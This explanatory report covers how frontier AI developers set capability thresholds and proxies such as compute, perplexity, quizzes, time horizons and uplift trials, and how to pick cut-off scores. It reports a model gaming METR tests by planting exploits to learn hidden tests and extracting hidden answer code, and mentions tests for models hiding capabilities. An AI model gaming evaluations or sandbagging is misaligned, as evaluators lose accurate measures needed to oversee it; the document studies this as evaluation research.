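# Setting thresholds for AI capability evaluations and approving better tests

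## From a feared harm to a test score

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Companies that build the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run some of these tests to find out whether a model could help cause a disaster, for example by coaching an amateur through making a biological weapon or by breaking into well-defended computer systems on its own. The companies have promised that if the results are bad enough, they will strengthen their safeguards before releasing the model, and in the worst cases before developing it any further. Governments have begun to build on this approach. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use, and signatories of the European Union's code of practice commit to defining measurable tiers of risk. Both texts appear in *Common Elements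 of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, a research group that tests AI models.

Because nobody can test for the disaster itself, testers measure something milder, such as how well a model answers questions about laboratory work. Someone then has to set a threshold for how good the answers can get before the company acts. The company will lock down harmless models if the threshold is too low and release a dangerous one if it is too high.

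The founding text of the practice is METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023 under the group's old name, ARC Evals. Anthropic adopted the first such policy the same month. A developer would state in advance which capabilities its current protections could handle, test for early signs that a model was outgrowing them, and pause if the protections could not catch up. METR hoped this would suit people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was, since both those who wanted a moratorium and those who thought the worry premature could accept a rule that halts development when tests find dangerous capabilities and otherwise lets it continue. METR added a condition in parentheses: "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies of this kind, and METR found capability thresholds in nine of them.

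### A novice, a model and a biological weapon

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, is a convenient place to follow one case from start to finish.

Setting a threshold begins with a feared harm. OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A biological attack could cause harm on either scale.

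The next step is a threat model, an account of how the harm could happen, including who would cause it, what they would use, and what stops them today. In METR's 2023 version, a person with enough expertise in biology could probably already build a dangerous weapon, so the main obstacle is a lack of expertise. A language model might supply that expertise by guiding a would-be terrorist through the protocols. OpenAI tracks a danger of this kind only if there is a plausible causal path to severe harm, a way to measure the relevant ability, and no good remedy once the harm has happened. The outcome must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.

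OpenAI derives a capability threshold from the threat model, describing an ability that would make stronger safeguards necessary. Here, that ability is giving a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI uses "novice" to mean someone with a basic relevant technical background. The help has to go beyond what that person could have got from unlimited use of 2021 tools, so a model that only repeats what a 2021 search engine would have found does not meet the threshold.

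OpenAI's testers can't watch novices build weapons, so they need a measurable proxy for the ability they care about. They ask the model about five stages of the process (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. They also check whether it can use relevant tools, for example to order materials online. How well such tests track real danger is a large, separate question.

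A proxy produces a score, and the developer needs a cut-off score at which it will act as if the model may have reached the capability threshold. OpenAI calls this an "indicative threshold" and sets it before running the test. The framework contains no figures, so the following example is invented. On a test of 100 troubleshooting questions, specialists think a model becomes able to get a novice past the main obstacles at around 80 correct answers. The developer sets the cut-off at 60, which leaves a safety margin of 20 points.

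When a model crosses the cut-off, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reads the results. It may conclude that the model has reached the threshold, or ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive, which can mean expert attempts to extract dangerous help, studies in a real laboratory, or testing by outsiders. Any developer can also run an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model's help with people who don't. After its review, the committee makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

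The last step is to choose safeguards based on the threat model. A model at the novice threshold needs tighter security, because a thief who copied its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) could run it without restrictions. It also needs protections against misuse before anyone outside the company can use it. These may include training the model to refuse, monitoring for users who get around the refusals, and limiting access to people the company trusts. METR had outlined the same two kinds of protection in 2023 and described what a developer should do if it lacks either. If it cannot stop users from getting help with weapons, it should not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot protect the weights, it should secure them as far as possible and develop no further models with such capabilities until its security improves.

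### What a score can hide

A model's score depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out its full ability through prompting, tools or further training. A model that strongly tends to refuse will score close to zero on a test full of questions about pathogens, but the score doesn't show what a user who got past the refusals could learn. OpenAI therefore tests a version that rarely refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better elicitation techniques.

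A cut-off can produce two kinds of error. A false alarm happens when a model that lacks the dangerous capability sets off the safeguards. For example, it might have learned enough from textbooks to score 70 on the invented test, but a novice who relied on it would still be unable to do the lab work. A miss happens when a model has the capability but doesn't set off the safeguards. Perhaps the testers gave it no way to search the scientific literature and it scored 50, but after release a user connected it to a search tool and got the help that the test had failed to bring out. Moving the cut-off makes one error less likely and the other more likely, so reducing both takes a better test. METR was already unsure in 2023 that anyone could build measures that reliably caught early warnings without "constantly sounding false alarms".

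Many of the tests in use are rule-out tests, which can show that a model lacks a capability but not that it has one. For example, a model that fails most of an undergraduate quiz on laboratory technique, even after serious elicitation, can't coach a novice through something harder. If a model passes, the testers know only that it might be able to.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the top threshold for cyberattacks. It also paused some of its work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Acting on such doubt, without a finding that the model has crossed the threshold, is precautionary activation. OpenAI made the stronger claim that Astra met the threshold on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, after further evaluations.

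### Compute, capability and risk

Developers and regulators could attach safeguards to quantities other than capability. The easiest to measure is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations to train counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties. A developer can forecast that figure before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, points out in its *Issue Brief* that a compute threshold can miss smaller models with harmful abilities and burden evaluators with large models that have only benign ones. It recommends using compute only as a first filter.

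A risk threshold directly addresses the harm people care about by stating how likely a harm of a given size may be before it becomes unacceptable. Other industries have used such thresholds for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. An AI equivalent might limit how much AI may raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack.

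A capability threshold is more closely tied to harm than a compute threshold is, and testers can check it more easily than they can estimate a risk. But it leaves out factors outside the model, such as how many people would want to misuse the model and how well society could defend itself.

Koessler and colleagues propose using a limit on risk to set capability thresholds. A company, or preferably a regulator, which they consider more legitimate, first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which maps the paths from a capability to a harm, and looks for the level of capability at which risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold and the main basis for day-to-day decisions.

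A toy version of the novice case shows both the appeal and the trouble. Let $n$ be the number of groups per year that would attempt an attack with the model's help, and $\Delta s$ the amount by which that help raises each group's chance of success. The added risk is roughly

$$\Delta R = n \times \Delta s$$

Suppose a society will tolerate one extra successful attack per thousand years, so $\Delta R$ may not exceed 0.001 a year. If five groups a year would try, the model may add at most 0.0002 to each group's chance of success. If one group would try every two years, the model may add up to 0.002. The limit therefore varies tenfold depending on a guess about how often groups would try.

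This is why the paper stops short of recommending that risk estimates determine decisions. It considers those estimates still highly unreliable, and notes that a company that must stay under a risk limit has an incentive to produce low ones. It still favors risk thresholds, partly because a company that sets its limit in advance will find it harder to argue afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The company would still be tempted to lower its estimate instead. The paper also argues that without a common measure of risk, a company may unknowingly set its threshold for one danger at a far higher level of risk than its threshold for another. And it observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to catastrophe and paid less attention to how likely that was, which can make thresholds stricter than the risk warrants.

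### The thresholds now in force

OpenAI has two capability levels, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the company must have safeguards in place before it deploys the model. A Critical capability opens a new kind of route to severe harm, with no ready precedent, and the company must also have safeguards in place during development.

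| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help towards a known threat, beyond 2021 tools | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws across many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal |
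| AI self-improvement | Is worth a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

These definitions come from version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025, and may change. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the document. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of it dates from December 2023 and, according to the company, no longer fits the systems it builds. No rewritten version appears to have come out by early December. OpenAI was still using the old levels on 5 November, when it rated a specialised hacking model Critical, up from High for its predecessor, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical'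 cybersecurity rating*. Yet in the 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

OpenAI has meanwhile proposed new rules alongside the framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It also mentioned that a framework to codify this was in preparation, but it is unclear whether that is the promised rewrite or a separate document. Late in the year, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company's chief executive and president proposed thresholds for the whole industry, with progress measured partly by perplexity, which is roughly how badly a model predicts text. Because perplexity tracks a model's general strength,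 a threshold based on it would work more like a compute threshold than like a description of what a novice could do.

Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and another for automated AI research. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. The older version 2.2, which METR quotes, had a similar pair of weapons thresholds. A model reached the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it. The higher one required that the model could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme.

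Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, the one that METR compared, the company works back from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines each level as the smallest set of capabilities that a model would need to cause that harm. The levels cover misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, which is the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A model reaches the level closest to the novice case if it helps actors with low to medium resources in a way that leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its size, so this capability threshold includes a risk threshold, though without a figure.

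OpenAI and Microsoft assign different risk levels to models that help novices. OpenAI rates a model High if it gives a novice meaningful help with a known biological threat. Microsoft reserves its top level, Critical, for a model that significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled actor, and places similar help to someone with a scientific or technical education one level lower. Neither company attaches a number to "meaningful" or "significantly", so the people who choose the cut-off score decide in practice what those words mean.

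## Why capability tests are crude proxies

Testers can't let novices try to build a biological weapon. They can let a model attack a mock target, but *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes why cyberattack abilities are still hard to test. Suppose the feared ability is finding unknown flaws in software. The tester gives the model code that contains a flaw, along with hidden text that it can reach only by exploiting the flaw. The model may remember the solution if the code was in its training data, or it may find a description of the flaw online. The tester can cut off internet access, but that makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have the internet. Nobody can determine a model's abilities from its inner workings either, so testers have to rely on indirect tests and expert judgement.

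A test's setup can also determine its result. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, a talk about tests his team built at Anthropic, David Duvenaud gives the example of testing whether a model can mislead people. Misleading them is easy if they trust the model or don't care about the answer, but it may be very hard if they are experts. Nobody knows how expert the victims of a real attack would be. Duvenaud also warns against being reassured when a model fails a few tests. A tester can always invent a task so hard that success would be terrifying, such as guessing someone's password by looking at them, but a model that fails it could still be dangerous.

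Developers therefore rely on proxies, and the ones that are cheapest to measure tend to be the furthest from the harm.

### Training compute

Training compute is the least direct proxy because it doesn't measure what the model learned. It also leaves out improvements made after training, such as connecting the model to tools.

The relation between compute and ability also changes over time. METR spent 11 weeks investigating AI research inside Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that this acceleration did not come from scaling up training compute faster. It attributed most of it, as of October 2026, to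 the use of AI in the research.

If developers keep getting more capability out of each unit of compute, a fixed limit such as the EU's $10^{25}$ operations will let through stronger models every year. Models just below the limit will then be more dangerous than their compute suggests, though compute can still overstate the danger of a large but harmless model.

### Perplexity

Perplexity is one step closer, because it measures something the model can do. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Testers give it text that it has not seen in training and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If there are $N$ tokens and the model gave the $i$-th one a probability of $p_i$, then

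$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in a text. If the model gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/32, their product is 1/512 and the cube root of that is 1/8, so the perplexity is 8. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

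On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own perplexity figures for its models in an essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The models were tested on OpenAI's internal code, and the scores are logarithms, so a perfect score would be 0. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and the latest models score below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1.

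Pachocki argues that a model gets most of its intelligence from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict a vast body of text, and that later training mainly draws out what is already there. Perplexity measures progress in pretraining directly and remains usable when models outgrow other tests. As evidence, he says OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began when it moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. He expects another leap at around 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what the new abilities will be or whether anyone is testing for them. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not pass until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*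 points out that he proposed no figure or date for the first limit.

Eight days later, on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman built on the essay in a joint post, which A News reported. In the post, OpenAI called perplexity, used "alongside other evaluations", the most promising basis for shared capability thresholds. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants the criteria at the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning whether developers can reliably watch what a model is doing.

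A perplexity limit would cover abilities that nobody has thought to describe. But a developer could not use it to determine whether a model helps with weapons, and Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about.

He also concedes that scores are hard to compare across laboratories, which use different test texts and train on different data. Scores also depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 100-character passage equally well, each giving it a total probability of $2^{-60}$, but one divides it into 20 tokens and the other into 30. Their average probabilities per token are $2^{-3}$ and $2^{-2}$, so their perplexities are 8 and 4. Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own text, with OpenAI's permission, and dividing the text the same way. The model scored 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who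 leads AI at Microsoft, suggested that laboratories might have to report bits per byte instead. Both models in the example would then score 0.6, which is 60 bits divided by 100 bytes. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes Suleyman's statement and argues that publishing scores is worthwhile even before they are comparable, because how scores change within one family of models is informative.

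Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not reflect gains from longer reasoning, and this is the most serious of his concessions for anyone who wants to base safety rules on it. Since late 2024, developers have made models much stronger by training them to reason at length before answering. As thezvi observes, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimates that, over the same period, the length of programming task OpenAI's best model could complete half the time rose from 4 minutes of human work to about 6 hours. A regulator tracking only perplexity would have missed most of this roughly ninetyfold increase.

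Perplexity is therefore likely to understate danger when progress comes from outside pretraining. Still, a METR employee quoted by thezvi, speaking in a personal capacity, considers it much better than compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Perplexity reflects those gains when they occur in pretraining. But its link to particular abilities is weaker than the mathematics story suggests. Perplexity and mathematical ability have both improved over time, as has almost everything else about these models, so one breakthrough at 0.76 is weak evidence of what will happen at 0.7. Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows the lowest possible score, and that as models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will represent larger leaps in ability.

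### Knowledge questions

With a set of exam questions, testers can at least choose the subject they are worried about. Questions are easy to run, and a computer can grade them. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review of eight AI developers for the research group Epoch AI, found that they were the most common kind of biological test that companies reported. Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

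Three question sets appeared most often, and they differ considerably in quality. The reviewers thought the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) read much like a science quiz, perhaps because it was designed to help make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. LAB-Bench tests whether a model would make a useful research assistant in biology. One part asks the model to find errors deliberately added to published laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could just look up the correct protocol. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the most informative of the three. It asks what has gone wrong in a complex virology experiment, with questions written so that the answers are not on the internet. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8%.

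Most of the other question sets had stopped being useful by then. Models were mostly below human experts on them in early 2023, and two years later they were well above the experts and close to full marks. Ho and Berg could not say what this meant for weapons. A model that does badly on such questions probably adds little risk. If it does well, the result is "highly ambiguous", because a novice needs more than correct answers. They compared the tests with what it takes to produce a weapon, and found large gaps:

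| What an attacker needs | What the tests covered in mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| Published knowledge of biology and dangerous agents | WMDP and LAB-Bench questions |
| Troubleshooting, including know-how that specialists can put into words | VCT, and an unpublished OpenAI test |
| Hands-on skill, learned by doing | Nothing, since the tests consisted of text and images |
| A laboratory and its supporting infrastructure | At most some planning of how to get access |
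| Repeated trial and error with physical materials | Nothing |

People who doubt that chatbots will lead to biological attacks tend to think the physical steps are the hard ones. Ho and Berg take this objection seriously but don't find it decisive. Expert virologists consider hands-on skill important but don't rank it far above the other obstacles. Many people already have access to a suitable laboratory, and some may not need one. The tests also cover a fair part of the process, so a high score should still increase concern.

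The review concludes that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It also concludes that nobody could rule this out, and that Anthropic was therefore largely justified in applying stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. These conclusions are consistent because the tests are designed to rule out a dangerous capability, not to demonstrate one.

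The scores in the review are out of date because models have improved greatly since June 2025. The gaps in the table remain, because written questions don't test laboratory skill, however strong the model is. For a threat that depends on physical work, knowledge questions mostly overstate danger, but they can understate it if they miss the particular help a novice would need. Outsiders often cannot check for this. Ho and Berg found that companies published so little about their private tests that readers had to take the results on trust, even though a company has an incentive to test lightly to avoid stronger safeguards. As far as the reviewers could tell, four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released no information on whether they had run biological tests.

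### Simulated tasks and METR's time horizon

A simulated task might give the model access to a computer and require it to fix a program, train a small model or break into a mock network. These tasks test skills that questions miss, such as planning and recovering from mistakes.

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from a second of human work to 30 hours. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them and recorded how long the successful attempts took. Then they ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve:

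$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success, $t$ is the time a human needs for the task, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For each model, the fit produces $\beta$, which measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$, the time horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero, so the chance of success is exactly 50%.

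Suppose a model has a time horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 0.86. The formula gives it an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person 24 minutes and a 20% chance of completing one that takes ten hours. Kwa and colleagues found roughly this pattern, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a time horizon measures how difficult a task a model can do, and models usually finish much faster than people. The horizon is often mistaken for the length of time a model can work by itself. The figure also applies mainly to software. In a note published in January 2026, one of the paper's main authors wrote that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter (METR 2026).

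The tasks are tidier than real work. Their goals are always clear, because a computer has to be able to score them. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* bases much of its criticism on differences that METR had already listed, including the absence of other people or agents and the small penalty for mistakes. Kwa and colleagues had found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. The results also depend on which humans are timed. When METR tried the method on its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code, and the models' performance was consistent with the contractors' times. A model with a two-hour horizon can therefore do tasks that would take a newcomer two hours but might take an experienced employee ten minutes.

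METR's researchers have more confidence in the trend than in any single value, and in 2025 they found similar rates of improvement on messy and tidy tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam disputes extrapolating that trend to real work. He cites data that OpenAI and Google released in 2026 about their internal use of AI, and argues that models handle much shorter tasks there than the charts imply and that the gap is growing. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

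Strong models caused a separate problem for the older set of tasks, because testers need tasks that a model fails in order to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and METR's estimate of about 12 hours for the model had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR came to regard any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable.

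Then, in June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ended up with three incompatible results. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had run with the same testing software. By cheating, METR means raising a score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task the model put exploits into its interim submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon depended on what METR did with such attempts:

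| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each treatment assumes something about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. METR's usual rule treats the model as unable to do tasks that it may never have honestly tried, so 11.3 hours could well be too low. The highest figure comes from crediting the model with solving problems that it bypassed. Discarding the attempts left METR without any data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

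METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, so it had to rely mostly on evidence outside the test to decide whether GPT-5.6 Sol reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It judged that the model fell short, because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. For a different threshold, such as one for breaking into computer systems, the discarded attempts might have been the most relevant ones, because a model that breaks into its own grading system has demonstrated some of that skill.

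### Red-teaming and uplift trials

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length and try to get dangerous help from it. They can follow up on an answer and judge whether it would work, which an automatically graded test can't do. Ho and Berg found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both used red-teaming to look for biological risks but had published few details. OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini, for instance, did not specify whether the red-teamers were experts.

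Capability tests can overstate or understate what users could do with a model, depending on who does the testing. A session with a virologist can overstate how much a novice would gain, because the virologist knows what to ask next and notices when the model is wrong, and a novice may not. But a few specialists working for a few days may miss a prompt that one of millions of users finds after release.

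An uplift trial is the proxy closest to the harm, because it measures what people achieve with the model's help. It compares them with a group that has only ordinary resources such as the internet. Every other proxy lacks this comparison, and so can miss that a model that knows a great deal adds nothing to what a novice could have found with a search engine. If the model adds nothing, both groups in a trial would do equally well.

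Most trials have nonetheless involved no physical work. In Anthropic's weapons-planning trial for Claude Opus 4 and Meta's earlier one for Llama 3, participants worked in text, so neither trial tested hands-on skill. Ho and Berg thought physical trials would probably be needed to answer the sceptics, and suggested that companies could run them every six months or so if running one for every model cost too much. Researchers have since run a laboratory trial with novices.

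Even a laboratory trial has to substitute a harmless task for the real one. The trial will overstate what the model adds if the substitute is too simple, or if the organisers provide a fully equipped laboratory that an attacker would have to find and pay for. But a trial may last only a few weeks when a real attempt could take far longer, and its participants are unlikely to be as determined as someone who wants to kill people. Those differences would make the model look less useful than it is.

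### Two directions of error

Many of these faults make the test easier than the real task, so a high score overstates the danger. The model answers questions when an attacker would have to grow something, or it works towards a goal that someone else has already made clear. The METR researcher who wrote the January note thinks this is hard to avoid in simulated tasks. Any task that a computer can grade can also serve as a training exercise, and companies train their models extensively on such exercises. To build a test that doesn't overstate the models' abilities at all, an outside tester would have to make more realistic exercises than the companies make for themselves.

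The opposite error is to underestimate what the model can do. METR tries to prevent this by first working on a small, separate set of tasks, where it chooses the software around the model and fixes failures unrelated to ability. After the full run, it checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. This typically takes at least a week or two, and a tester in a hurry can easily mistake a poor setup for a weak model. A model might also do badly on purpose. Duvenaud's team included a test of whether a model can hide dangerous capabilities from its evaluators.

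Gekker and colleagues point out that false alarms can lead to misses. If a test is too strict, people may stop trusting it and ignore it when the danger is real.

There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. A biology test can omit all laboratory work and also be poorly elicited, and evaluators can't tell from the score alone which fault matters more. The faults also need different remedies. More elicitation will raise a score that was too low. If the test is easier than the real task, more elicitation will also bring the model closer to full marks without getting a novice any further in the laboratory, and only a harder test can fix that.

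## Choosing the cut-off score and the safety margin

A developer with an imperfect test still has to decide which score should trigger safeguards. One way is to estimate how much harm a false alarm and a miss would each do, and pick the action with the lower expected loss.

### When safeguards are worth their cost

Let $p$ be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability. Safeguards cost $s$, which the developer and its users bear whether or not the model is dangerous. A dangerous model without safeguards causes an expected loss of $L$, averaged over all outcomes, including those in which nobody attempts an attack. With safeguards, a fraction $r$ of that loss remains.

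The expected loss is $pL$ without safeguards and $s + prL$ with them. The developer should therefore act when

$$s + prL < pL, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{s}{(1-r)L}$$

Suppose safeguards cost 1 unit, a dangerous model would cause a loss of 100, and safeguards leave a fifth of that loss ($r = 0.2$). The developer should apply the safeguards when the probability of danger is above 1/80, or 1.25%.

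An example with 80 models shows why the figure is so low. If each has exactly this probability of being dangerous, then on average one is dangerous and 79 are harmless. Protecting all 80 costs 80 units, but it also cuts the loss from the dangerous model from 100 units to 20, so the developer breaks even. If the probability were even slightly higher, the developer would do better to protect every model, even though almost none would need it.

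The answer depends heavily on the inputs:

| Cost of safeguards ($s$) | Loss from an unprotected dangerous model ($L$) | Fraction of loss that remains ($r$) | Act when danger is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.2 | 1.25% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.125% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.2 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.9 | 10% |

The threshold in the last row is higher because weak safeguards prevent less loss for their cost. A developer with weak safeguards should therefore consider something stronger. Suppose it could remove the whole loss by withholding the model, at a cost of 5. The expected loss with the original safeguards is $1 + 20p$, so withholding is better when $p$ is above 20%. This developer would release the model without safeguards when $p$ is below 1.25%, release it with safeguards between 1.25% and 20%, and withhold it above 20%.

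The probability that justifies action also depends on whose losses count. Most of the harm from an attack would fall on people outside the company. If the company counted only the tenth of the loss that would fall on itself, it would wait until the probability reached 12.5%, while a regulator that counted all of the loss would want action at 1.25%, even if the two agreed on everything about the model.

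### Turning a score into a probability

The rule needs a probability, but a test produces a score. In the invented test of 100 troubleshooting questions, specialists thought that a model would become dangerous at around 80 correct answers. Suppose "around" means a bell curve centred on 80 with a standard deviation of 9 points, so that the specialists give about a two-in-three chance that the true danger point lies between 71 and 89. A model that scores $x$ is dangerous if the true danger point is $x$ or lower, which has probability

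$$p(x) = \Phi\left(\frac{x - 80}{9}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With the losses from the first example, this gives:

| Score | Probability of danger | Expected loss without safeguards | Expected loss with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.04% | 0.04 | 1.01 |
| 60 | 1.3% | 1.31 | 1.26 |
| 70 | 13% | 13.3 | 3.7 |
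| 80 | 50% | 50 | 11 |

Safeguards become worthwhile just below a score of 60, so a cut-off of 60 and a margin of 20 points are about right under these assumptions. If the specialists were surer of the danger point and the standard deviation were 5, a margin of 11 points would be enough. With a standard deviation of 15, the developer would need 34. A test that tracks the danger more closely therefore allows a smaller margin without adding risk.

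The curve is hard to estimate because nobody has a set of models known to have helped novices build weapons. With such a set, and another of models known to be harmless, a statistician could test them all and count how many were dangerous at each score. Even after an uplift trial, someone must judge how the result carries over to a real attack. The centre and width of the curve are therefore both mostly expert judgement.

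Rule-out tests show how much can rest on such judgement. Suppose that before a test, specialists put the probability of danger at 2%. They expect a dangerous model to pass the test 99% of the time and a harmless one to pass half the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, says that

$$\frac{P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{dangerous})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{harmless})}$$

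Before the test, the probability that the model is dangerous is 2%. If the model fails, that probability drops to about 0.04% and the developer can safely do nothing. If it passes, the probability rises only to 3.9%. Suppose models improve until 99% of harmless ones also pass. A pass then leaves the probability unchanged at 2%. That is still above the 1.25% threshold, so the developer should apply safeguards, but it would be doing so because of the specialists' estimate from before the test. This is one way to arrive at precautionary activation.

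Companies' procedures leave much to judgement at this step. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), replaced by a new version in February 2026, a model could keep its ordinary safeguards only if staff made a case that it was far enough below the thresholds. They had to map the likely routes to harm, run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and show that realistic attackers could not draw those skills out. They also had to forecast how much the results would improve before the next full round of tests. The policy describes these forecasts as informal and the questions behind them as open research. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decided whether the case was good enough.

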